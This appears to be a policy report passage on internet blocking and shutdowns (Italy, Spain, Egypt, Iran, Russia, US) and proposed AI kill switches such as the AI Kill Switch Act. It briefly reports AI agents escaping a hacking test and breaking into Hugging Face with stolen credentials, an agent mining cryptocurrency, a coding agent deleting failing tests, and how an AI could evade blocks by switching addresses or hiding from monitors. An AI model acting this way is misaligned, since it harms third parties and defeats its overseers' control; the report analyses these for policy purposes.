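Within a month of its launch, Piracy Shield blocked an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. The best-known mistake happened on the evening of Saturday 19 October 2024, when the sports streaming company DAZN submitted for blocking a domain name that Google Drive uses to deliver files. Google Drive and YouTube went down in Italy for several hours, and some users had trouble until the next day because DNS servers had stored the false answer. Blocking by domain name is normally more precise than blocking by IP address, but it still cuts off legitimate services when someone submits the wrong name. AGCOM formally warned DAZN to be more careful, according to the regulator's press release, *Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati ad accreditarsi* (2024).

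The mistake was obvious because so many people use Google Drive. Sommese and colleagues looked for mistakes that had attracted no attention. They started with a blocklist leaked on GitHub and checked it against AGCOM's web page and a similar page run by an Italian internet provider. This gave them 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names that Piracy Shield had blocked by June 2025. They then searched DNS records for other sites that depended on the same addresses and names, and checked whether each site that responded had anything to do with streaming.

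The blocks were still affecting 7,114 other site names, of which 1,931 responded. The researchers classified 510 of these as unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites, and could not classify the other 804. They found another 665 legitimate sites that the blocks had previously affected. An Italian marketing company and 19 Albanian websites that shared one address were completely unreachable from Italy.

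The affected sites had been blocked for about 320 days on average. That figure covers only uncorrected mistakes, because the researchers had no dates for blocks that AGCOM had already lifted. Google's services came back within hours, while a small firm could lose its Italian visitors for most of a year. The same rules applied to both, but a mistake is much easier to get corrected when many people notice it.

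Many of these firms probably had no part in piracy and had simply rented addresses that pirates used before them. Hosting companies reassign addresses when a customer leaves, and pirates leave often. The researchers found 453 addresses that had been leased after Piracy Shield blocked them, of which AGCOM had unblocked two.

The study also contains some evidence in the platform's favour. Just 131 addresses, about 1.2 per cent of those still blocked at the time, accounted for 508 of the 510 legitimate sites. The true share of blocked addresses with legitimate sites is higher, since the researchers could judge only websites that responded, but they found no legitimate website on most of the blocked addresses. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found something similar for the blocklists used in computer security, where almost half the listed addresses hosted a single site.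 The harm from blocking an address therefore depends mainly on whether the address is shared.

### Spain's match-day blocks

Spain's blocks affect IP addresses that many websites share. In December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona ordered internet providers to block addresses that were streaming matches from LaLiga, the top football league, without permission. Unlike in Italy, a judge authorised the blocks in advance, but LaLiga chooses the addresses. Its president said in March 2025 that the league blocked around 3,000 addresses every weekend.

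The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that measures internet censorship, studied the blocks from January to June 2026. Volunteers' devices in Spain tried to connect to a range of addresses, and OONI compared the results with those from a machine in Frankfurt. It generally counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90 per cent of attempts from a Spanish network failed and fewer than 1 per cent of attempts from Frankfurt did. It then worked out which of 9.2 million popular site names led to the blocked addresses.

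OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that the blocks affected 554,507 domain names, about 6 per cent of those tested. During most matches, blocking between 4 and 20 IP addresses affected more than 400,000 domain names. The total of 554,507 includes the pirate sites, and it doesn't measure how many people in Spain wanted to visit the other sites. Those other sites included the websites of UNICEF in Italy, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo.

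Blocking a few addresses can take down many sites because, as in the Austrian case, companies such as Cloudflare and Squarespace put thousands of customers behind a single address. One blocked Squarespace address served 18,592 of the sites on OONI's list. Amazon more often gives customers their own addresses, so blocking one usually does less damage. OONI's figures average about 226 site names per blocked Cloudflare address and fewer than three per blocked address on Amazon's main network.

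In Spain, most providers impose blocks just before kick-off and lift them soon after the final whistle, so a service blocked by mistake is usually cut off for only a few hours, though it may be blocked again at the next match. Italy's Piracy Shield does not limit blocks to match times. Most of its blocking requests arrive at weekends, when matches are played, but 98.6 per cent of the addresses on the leaked list were still blocked in June 2025.

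Russia took address blocking much further in April 2018, when it tried to block Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to give the security services its encryption keys. Telegram kept moving to new addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the regulator kept blocking them, eventually more than 16 million in all. Unrelated businesses lost their websites and online services. Most users could still open Telegram, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020. An AI agent with access to rented cloud machines could switch addresses in the same way.

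### Did the blocks reduce piracy?

Rights holders have a serious case for fast blocking, because a live match loses most of its value when it ends and an order that takes effect the next day comes too late. LaLiga estimates that illegal broadcasts cost Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year. According to a 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office, cited by OONI, address blocking may be the only practical option when a hosting company won't cooperate or a piracy app doesn't use site names. An AGCOM commissioner, Massimiliano Capitanio, told Il Sole 24 Ore that Italy's measures are "targeted and proportionate".

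Piracy in Italy seems to have fallen. *Italy: Anti-piracy efforts seeing success* (Pekic, 2026) reports a survey for FAPAV, the Italian anti-piracy federation, in which 37 per cent of the population admitted to piracy in 2025, 4 per cent lower than in 2024 and 7 per cent lower than in 2023. But the survey covers films and series as well as sport, and it has no comparison group like the ones economists used to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italy was also threatening pirates' customers with penalties, and 60 per cent of respondents thought they were likely to be caught, so fear of a fine could explain the fall as well as blocking could.

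Technical evidence suggests that many pirates moved to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues had address histories for 6,630 of the blocked domain names, and 4,039 of these later pointed to at least one new address that wasn't on the blocklist. A user could often reach the stream there by switching to a DNS service that ignored Italy's orders.

The number of Piracy Shield blocks has grown quickly. In January 2026, Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reported over 65,000 blocked domain names and around 14,000 blocked IP addresses. By October the totals had passed 121,000 and 20,000, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). These totals show how much the platform blocks but not how well the blocking works, because a pirate who changes address ten times adds ten blocks and may still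 keep every customer.

### Cloudflare's refusal to take part

Much of the over-blocking would stop if the companies that operate shared IP addresses did the blocking themselves. Cloudflare can refuse to serve one pirate site to Italian visitors without blocking other sites at the same address. In February 2025, AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block the domain names and IP addresses listed on Piracy Shield. Cloudflare declined to register, and AGCOM fined it €14.2 million.

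In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Cloudflare's account of the dispute, Nemeroff and Terrell object that private media companies choose what to block, that site owners get no hearing beforehand and that the public cannot find out who asked for a block. They also argue that the law caps fines at 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Italy, or about €140,000 in this case, and that AGCOM wrongly based its fine on worldwide revenue. The European Commission had criticised the platform's lack of oversight in June 2025. AGCOM responds that a very large share of the illegal sites it blocks use Cloudflare.

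The regional administrative court in Lazio rejected Cloudflare's challenge in a ruling that became public in July 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*, Cloudflare argued, among other things, that only the Portuguese authorities could act against it because its legal base is in Portugal. OpenAI had won a similar argument in Rome four months earlier, but under EU privacy law, which has its own rules on which country's regulator is in charge. Cloudflare has said it will appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

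Cloudflare also made threats soon after the fine. TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* quotes its statement that it was considering ending free security services for users in Italy and removing its servers from Italian cities. Companies like Cloudflare have considerable bargaining power because regulators need their cooperation to block sites precisely. Cloudflare is also one of the gateways that check AI agents' signatures, so a government that planned to stop agents by revoking their credentials might also have to negotiate with it.

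### A filter that is right 99 per cent of the time

Blocking under Piracy Shield starts with a person who has watched the stream. A kill switch for AI traffic might instead have to rely on software that guesses which connections come from AI. If AI connections are rare, even very accurate software will flag many other connections by mistake.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million connections pass through a filter that catches 99 per cent of its target and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else.

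| Target | Target's connections | Target connections blocked | Other connections blocked | Share of blocks that hit the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI agents | 50,000 | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |
| One rogue system | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The filter is equally accurate in both rows. But when the target is a single rogue system, the other 999,900 connections are innocent, and the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, or 9,999. That is about a hundred innocent connections for each one it was meant to stop. To bring the ratio down to one to one, the filter could wrongly block only about one innocent connection in 10,000.

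The first row looks much better only if the regulator wants to stop every agent. If it wants to stop just the rogue system, and that system's 100 connections are among the 50,000, nearly all of the 49,500 blocked agent connections are also lawful. A separate port would keep the filter from misclassifying people as agents, but a rogue agent would have no reason to use it.

A filter can do better by looking for something more specific, such as an address that a victim has already reported, as Piracy Shield does. But experience with Piracy Shield suggests that this could also cut off legitimate users, because the address may be shared, or the attacker may leave it within hours and the block may then affect whoever uses it next.

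### Over-blocking when the target is an AI system

AI services share clouds with other companies' websites and databases, so an address block aimed at an AI system could also cut off legitimate services, as the Spanish blocks did.

*Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) simulates the blocking of Snowflake, a tool that helps people get around censorship by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers. In the simulation, a censor could block over half of the relays it observed without affecting any of the hundred most popular sites, because most relays were on networks run by consumer internet providers. Blocking large cloud networks as well did much more damage. Adding Amazon's main network raised the share of top sites affected from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent, and adding Cloudflare's raised it from 8.2 to 17.8 per cent. If an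 AI had spread to home computers, blocking their addresses might take down few websites, but it would cut off the households that owned the computers.

Counting websites also understates the harm, because software depends on addresses that people never visit. The Spanish blocks hit Amazon storage addresses from which other companies' programs fetch files, and a registry from which engineers' tools download components. Software is starting to depend on AI models in the same way. A hospital's records system might send doctors' notes to a model for summarising, or a bank might use one to check payments for fraud. If a regulator blocked the model's address, the hospital's software might freeze, and the staff might not know that it had used AI. If the records system shared an address with the model, the hospital could lose access to its records too.

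A regulator could reasonably accept some over-blocking in an emergency if the block worked. Stopping an attack on a power grid matters far more than protecting a football broadcast, and might justify cutting off 400,000 websites for an hour. But Telegram kept working despite the blocking of 16 million addresses, and a capable AI agent may be at least as hard to block. Unlike a football match, an AI incident also has no scheduled end, so officials would have no set time to lift the block.

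Exempting shared addresses from blocking, as the EU's intellectual property office recommends for piracy, would prevent most of the damage to legitimate services. But it would also let targets avoid blocking by moving behind a shared address. Many pirates already use Cloudflare, and an AI system could rent space behind a shared address just as easily.

Another option is a list of critical services that nobody may block. Sommese and colleagues consider such a list a good start but doubt it can be complete, because even the operators of critical services often don't know everything their systems depend on. For example, the list might include a hospital but omit the company that hosts its records system.

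Better procedure would help more, mainly by ending wrongful blocks sooner. Sommese and colleagues want AGCOM to stop blocking IP addresses, limit domain-name blocks to the length of the match, notify owners immediately and publish the block list so that outsiders can spot errors. France's experience offers some support for this. Its regulator used to verify each request before internet providers acted, and the blocks expired. The researchers found few complaints of over-blocking there, which they attribute mainly to the time limits. France has since passed a bill to allow immediate blocking, because verification takes too long during a live match. An AI emergency would put officials under the same time pressure.

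A fast blocking platform can also become a target. Sommese and colleagues warn that an attacker who gained access to Piracy Shield could request a block on critical national infrastructure, and internet providers would have to carry it out within 30 minutes, with no formal way to object first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so a regulator would have to secure an AI kill switch against the AI systems it is meant to stop.

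## Internet shutdowns and the risk of political misuse

The government that controls a blocking platform could misuse it, as attackers could. It could turn the platform on political opponents, even if lawmakers created it for emergencies, because whoever controls an emergency switch usually also decides what counts as an emergency. Once the switch exists, the government can use it quickly and with little effort, and people who have lost their connection can't easily organise, complain or show the outside world what is happening to them.

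No government is known to have operated a kill switch for AI traffic as a category, so the best evidence on the risk of political misuse comes from governments that have shut down the internet.

### Egypt in January 2011

Protests against Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak began around 25 January 2011. Two days later, the government ordered internet providers to shut down. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. The providers withdrew their announcements, so networks abroad could no longer route traffic to Egypt. About 2,500 of the country's 2,928 blocks of addresses disappeared within 20 minutes, and an hour later Dainotti and colleagues could see only 176.

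Egypt probably had no single switch for shutting down the internet. Scientific American reported that five large providers went offline one after another, about three minutes apart, which suggests that an official phoned each of them. The government had few companies to call, and all the links to Egypt's undersea cables ended at one building in Cairo that the state telecom company controlled. Dainotti and colleagues conclude that this concentration made the shutdown easy and that the shutdown needed no new technology.

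The government let the stock exchange and two national banks stay online until the evening of 31 January, while schools, embassies and most businesses lost their connections. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011) reported that cables carrying traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seemed unaffected.

Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown was fast and easy to reverse. When it ended on 2 February, after five and a half days, most of the country's address blocks came back within half an hour. President Hosni Mubarak still resigned on 11 February. An Egyptian court fined him and two former ministers over the shutdown that May, but a higher court cancelled the fines in 2018.

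### Iran's blackouts of 2026

Iran cut its population off from the internet twice in 2026. The first blackout began on 8 January, during nationwide protests, and lasted until 25 January. The second began on 28 February, about an hour after the United States and Israel attacked the country. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the full cut-off to 1 March and its end to 26 May, 86 days later.

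Iran's internet providers depend on a state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, for their international connections. Unlike the Egyptian providers, this company left most route announcements in place and silently discarded traffic at the border. Between 80 and 88 per cent of Iran's address blocks still appeared reachable, so services that monitored only the routes could not detect the blackout. Other measurements showed it clearly, including an internet-wide scan in March that found only about 1 per cent of the usual number of Iranian machines.

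*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that cutting the country off in January took just over two hours. At first the authorities also disabled landlines, the domestic network and even the SIM cards of privileged users. During the second blackout, most people could use the domestic network, and the government let selected groups reach some or all of the global internet, a tiered system described in Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026).

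| Tier | Who had it | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| "White internet" | Senior officials and journalists whose names a ministry held | The unfiltered internet |
| "Internet Pro" | Registered companies, lawyers, academics, doctors and some journalists | Usually no more than ten foreign platforms; for doctors, mainly WhatsApp |
| No special access | Everyone else | Domestic services, or the global internet through an expensive VPN |

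Internet Pro cost 40,000 tomans (about €0.20) per gigabyte, while people without it paid around 500,000 tomans per gigabyte to use a VPN. A café owner in Tehran told Euronews that a gigabyte a day cost about €75 a month. An Iranian industry official estimated the damage to the digital economy at around $1 billion in the first 50 days. Informal traders who sold through Instagram and WhatsApp were among the worst affected, and many of them did not qualify for Internet Pro.

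Iran's government blamed the war for the blackout, and its spokeswoman promised normal service "once the shadow of war is gone" (Gulf News, *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*). The fighting lasted about 40 days (Payande, 2026, *The price of access*), but the blackout continued for roughly seven weeks after that. Service did not fully recover even then. In late June, Habibinia (2026) reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that connections had become even slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. Filterwatch (2026), which monitors Iranian censorship, found that an official strategy approved in February requires the country to be able to disconnect from the global internet in a crisis.

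A more precise shutdown does less harm each day, but it can also be easier to prolong. Iran's 2019 shutdown lasted about six days. In 2022, the authorities cut mobile service at night but left fixed lines running, which Aceto and colleagues attribute to a wish to limit economic and political damage. The 2026 tiers probably had a similar effect. Officials and large companies kept enough access to keep working, so they had less reason to press for an end to the blackout.

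### How often governments do this, and why

Access Now, a digital rights group, publishes a yearly count of shutdowns with a coalition of other organisations. The latest edition, *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India had 65.

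Of the shutdowns, 125 occurred during armed conflict, 64 during protests or political instability, and 12 around elections, while 11 were attempts to stop cheating in exams. Some shutdowns fall into more than one of these groups. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, they cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties.

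According to Rosson and Anthonio, Iran's blackout in January 2026 was an effort to hide its violence against protesters. By 12 February, a rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings.

Some governments had a more plausible purpose but still failed to achieve it. Thailand twice cut internet, telephone and electricity services to places just across the border in Myanmar to stop online fraud. The fraud compounds switched to satellite internet and their own generators, then sold electricity to their neighbours at a large markup.

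Access Now's count of shutdowns is limited evidence for the misuse objection. The group opposes every shutdown, and its definition is broad enough to include blocks on single apps and damage from missile strikes on power stations. The count also leaves out cases where a government could have shut down the internet but didn't. The figures are therefore good evidence of how governments use shutdowns, but not of how likely a given government is to misuse a new switch.

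### Russia built the control point first

Egypt and Iran had few international connections to close, but Russia had thousands of internet providers. Its failed attempt to block Telegram in 2018 depended on all of them applying blocklists from the regulator, Roskomnadzor. The "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019, gave the state more direct control by requiring providers to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor supplies and can operate remotely. The law also lets Roskomnadzor take over traffic routing when it identifies a threat to the network.

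Supporters presented the law as a defence that would keep the Russian internet running if foreign countries cut it off. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the equipment to slow down Twitter, saying that the company had failed to delete illegal posts. The rule applied to any site name containing "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com. A year later, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the authorities blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. By then the equipment was in place across much of the country.

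Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) links widespread disruptions in Russia in 2025 to alleged drone threats and major political events. The drone explanation could be genuine, since drones can use mobile networks. Mobile operators can also turn off data without Roskomnadzor's equipment, so these shutdowns did not necessarily result from the 2019 law. The Twitter case is better evidence that a government can install a control point for one purpose and use it for another within two years.

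### Emergency powers in the United States

American presidents have had emergency powers over communications since long before the internet. The table compares them with two later schemes.

| Power | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 706 of the Communications Act, radio | The president, after proclaiming a war, disaster or other national emergency | Compensation if the government takes over a station |
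| Section 706, wired networks | The president, after proclaiming a war or threat of war | Compensation; the power ends within six months of the war or threat |
| SOP 303, mobile networks | State homeland security advisers or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | A federal centre verifies the request and asks whether the shutdown is necessary |
| 2010 Senate bill | The president, after declaring a cyber emergency | 30 days at a time, but renewable |

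Congress extended section 706 to wired networks in 1942, when "wire" meant telephones and telegraphs. The wording might cover an internet provider's cables, but no court appears to have ruled on that.

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president impose emergency measures on the operators of critical networks during a major cyberattack. Critics called it an "internet kill switch" bill. Lieberman rejected the label, but told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked how officials would decide which networks were critical and how they would protect free speech. They also objected to letting emergencies be renewed beyond 30 days.

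The sponsors replied that section 706 was already so broad that the bill would narrow the president's powers. The argument was reasonable, since a statute with a time limit can restrain a president more than an old one with vague boundaries. The bill expired without a vote in either chamber. In February 2011, weeks after Egypt's shutdown, the sponsors introduced a new version that expressly denied the government any authority to shut down the internet, but it did not pass either.

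Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) came from an improvised shutdown. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials cut mobile service in parts of New York for fear of a similar attack. *The FOIA Fight for SOP 303* (2015) describes the result as a mess that the government itself acknowledged. A presidential advisory committee then had a task force draw up a procedure meant to stop people from detonating bombs by phone. Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks* reports that the procedure covers shutdowns of anything from a single tunnel to a whole metropolitan area.

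Public bodies in democracies can also use communications shutdowns against protests. In August 2011 San Francisco's transit authority, BART, cut mobile service in several stations for three hours to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, BART "supposedly" used SOP 303. However, BART controlled the underground equipment and could have acted without it.

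In 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked DHS for the text of SOP 303, and DHS refused. A district court ruled for EPIC, but in 2015 an appeals court held that much of the document, if not all, could stay secret, because publishing it might endanger lives in an emergency, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, by which time EPIC (2016) had obtained a redacted copy. The courts did not consider whether a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful.

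No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, which counts against the view that every emergency power ends in abuse. Elections, courts and a hostile press may have deterred them, but practical difficulties may have too. A president would have to reach thousands of internet providers and would face immediate lawsuits over an untested statute. A purpose-built AI switch with clear legal authority would remove both obstacles.

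### What carries over to AI

A switch that affected only AI would do much less damage than an internet blackout. People could still call an ambulance and pay for food. They could also send a journalist a video of the police shooting at a crowd, so a government trying to hide a massacre would gain little from the switch.

People use AI models to look up facts, translate foreign news and write what they publish, so a government could find it useful to block one company's model before an election while leaving a more compliant rival available. The closest evidence comes from blocks on single platforms. Rosson and Anthonio counted 94 of these in 40 countries in 2025, up from 58 in 27 countries in 2023. Most affected social networks and messaging apps, but when protests broke out in Togo in June 2025, the authorities also blocked the search engine DuckDuckGo.

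A government can block a platform under a rule that looks neutral. On 4 September 2025, Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered as its rules required. Mass protests followed, in which more than 75 people reportedly died. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. A compulsory registry for AI agents would similarly let an official set conditions that a foreign company critical of the government was sure to refuse, then block the company for failing to register.

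The official might also have a genuine safety reason. Suppose that two companies' agents have both broken out of their test environments, and the government halts only those of the company whose chatbot describes a minister's corruption. The order would cite a real failure. To show that the order was political, the company would have to prove that its rival's agents had the same fault, and the evidence would probably be in the rival's private logs. As with Italy's treatment of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, outsiders would struggle to tell from two cases whether the motive was political.

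Credential systems raise a further problem because they identify each agent's owner. Iran's white internet also granted access by identity. Mansour Beytaf, a former newspaper editor, told Euronews of refusing to give a personal phone number to get it. A national halt on AI agents would need a list of exemptions for hospitals and power companies. The exemptions would make the halt more precise, but they would also let the government reward its supporters.

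An AI block is politically easier to sustain than an internet shutdown, since most voters would lose a convenience rather than their livelihood. But users could often switch to another model or download one, which limits what a government gains by blocking a single company.

### Safeguards and how they have performed

Defenders of an emergency switch can argue that good law would prevent most of this misuse, starting with a narrow trigger. The law could permit a block only when, for example, an AI system has escaped its operator's control and is damaging essential services. That would rule out blocks to stop exam cheating or protests, which a "national security" trigger would not. But a narrow trigger gives little protection if the person who controls the switch also decides whether the trigger has been met, as the president does under section 706. Iran's second blackout began during a real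 war, so even a trigger limited to war would have allowed it. Such a trigger would have helped more if the law had also required the block to end with the fighting. Proving that a narrow trigger applies can also take too long, as the Hugging Face case showed.

Requiring court approval before a shutdown gives a judge the chance to refuse it. Judges often become involved too late. The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled in 2025 that Senegal's shutdowns had been unlawful, about two years after they took place. Appeal rules, such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act, also apply only after an order has been issued. Since 2013, California officials have generally needed a court order before interrupting phone or internet service, though in extreme emergencies they may act first and must then promptly apply to a court. This kind of law would probably have stopped BART from cutting service,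 because BART had time to plan. Approval offers less protection when it covers a whole blocking scheme rather than each target, as with LaLiga's blocks in Spain, and almost none where judges are not independent of the government.

Officials must justify continuing an order that expires automatically. Expiry might have helped end the 75 shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio found still running at the start of 2026. Its effect depends largely on who can renew the order. Under the 30-day periods in the 2010 Senate bill, a blackout as long as Iran's second one would have needed only two renewals. A president could sign those alone, whereas a vote in the legislature would force a public debate. Expiry also carries a risk specific to AI, because a dangerous agent could return to service if officials missed the deadline. Expiry therefore suits blocks on whole services better than the revocation of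 one agent's credentials.

Requiring several key-holders to approve an order could prevent one official from acting alone, but it would slow approval. In an invented example where the holders act independently, each would approve an improper order 20 per cent of the time, and officials could reach each holder within ten minutes 90 per cent of the time.

| Approval needed | Improper order passes | Enough holders reachable in ten minutes |
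|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 97% |
| All three | 1% | 73% |

Requiring two of three key-holders to approve an order is safer and quicker than relying on one person. But if all three owe their jobs to the same minister, they will tend to approve the same orders, and the chance of misuse rises back towards 20 per cent. Egypt's shutdown needed the cooperation of at least five companies, and all five complied. In Iran, President Masoud Pezeshkian's government said it opposed discrimination in internet access, while the Supreme National Security Council, which Pezeshkian also chairs, approved Internet Pro. The key-holders would need to come from institutions that can safely refuse an order, such as a court, an opposition-led committee of the legislature and an independent regulator.

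A public log would record who ordered each block, against whom, why and for how long. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025 despite its publication rule, which suggests that publication alone doesn't deter a government. But a log would give courts and journalists a record to examine, which EPIC lacked for years. The appeals court's worry about helping attackers is a fair reason to delay publishing some details, but not to conceal an order's existence permanently. When a whole country goes offline, outside monitoring can partly replace a log because millions of people notice. If an official revoked the credentials of one newspaper's AI agents, the newspaper might be the only one to notice, and without a log it could not easily tell the order from a technical fault.

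## Switches held by AI companies and data centres: the American and British proposals

A company that runs an AI model can stop it without interfering with anyone's internet connection, and the main American proposals rely on this. The best known is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order them to use it.

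### Who the bill covers

The bill covers companies that operate a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

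TechTarget, a technology news site, expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill mostly to major AI developers and systems builders. That spares small firms the expense, but the CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, supports this objection because it is a small model whose training probably cost far less than $100 million.

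The computing threshold also depends on the price of chip time. Suppose a company trained a model with 40 million hours of chip time. At $3 an hour, the computing would cost $120 million, and the bill would cover the model. At $2 an hour, it would cost $80 million, and the bill could exclude the model even though it was no safer. DHS could correct for this when it made its required yearly updates to the definitions of covered companies and systems. Those updates would also let officials widen or narrow the law without a vote in Congress.

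### What companies would have to be able to do

Each covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running, so that it produces no more answers or actions
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the whole system down

The first and last overlap, but a "system" may also include the software around a model, such as the program that lets an agent use a browser or send payments. That software could keep working through its queue after the model had stopped.

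Suspending one account is the most precise of these measures. It is also the most open to political misuse, because the bill lets either the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identify the account. The grounds can be a risk of a serious incident or a risk that the user will break the law or the company's terms of service.

When DHS writes the detailed rules, it must consider requiring graduated responses, though it could leave them out of the final version. A company might slow the model down, reduce its computing power or disable one capability before suspending it. If the travel agent from the earlier example started making bookings that nobody wanted, the company could disable payments but let it keep answering questions about timetables. The company could also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. This could keep a hospital's records system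 working if the earlier version didn't have the same fault.

This kind of fine control is already available commercially. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs for its task.

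DHS would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies could therefore have to build their switches before DHS published the standards.

### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident". The bill defines four kinds, including sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended AI behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; and an AI system hiding a capability, intention or action from the software that monitors it or shuts it down.

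The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include an AI that defies instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the files that hold what it learned in training. But the definition isn't limited to these examples. If a company tells a coding agent to repair a program and the agent deletes the tests that the program was failing, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. On a literal reading, the company would have to report the incident, and DHS could respond with an order. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over a few deleted tests. Still, under a definition this broad, officials would have many incidents to choose from and could act on some companies' incidents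 while ignoring others'.

The power is also narrower than some supporters suggest. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes it as applying when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, credible risk triggers the graduated steps that DHS might require companies to prepare, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". If DHS learned that a model could disable a power grid but had not yet misbehaved, the bill would give DHS no power to intervene.

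### Would it have covered the OpenAI incident?

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the copy on its website is stamped 13 July, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed anything. The drafters almost certainly did not have that case in mind, which may explain why the bill fits it badly.

The bill's exemption for testing may exclude the breakout by OpenAI's models, which were taking a hacking test at the time. All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that simulates real conditions, uses an attacker's methods and takes place in a controlled environment.

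DHS could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the internet, because the environment was no longer controlled. Hugging Face had also never agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI could reply that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which must mean tests that do not meet the definition of red-teaming, perhaps because nobody controlled the environment. The CyberScoop article also reads the bill as excluding the incidents that prompted it. The wording seems to favour OpenAI, although a court might disagree.

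A second doubt is whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the incident involved a model OpenAI had not released, and reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But although the bill applies only to companies that offer a large system to others, it defines a large system by computing power alone. Once ChatGPT had brought OpenAI under the law, the company's unreleased models might be covered too.

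Even without these problems, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and so would a national block. The bill might have helped afterwards, because DHS would have to verify any shutdown it ordered, and an inspection might have found the version of the model that OpenAI had missed.

Congress could repair the exemption by limiting it to tests that affect only systems whose owners have agreed to take part. Companies could then still provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a federal order, but an attack on an outsider would not be exempt, even if it began as a test.

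### From the order to the courtroom

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. No judge would be involved at this stage.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company obeys the order, preserves the model's weights and records, tells users and confirms the shutdown | As soon as practicable |
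| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | Five days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |
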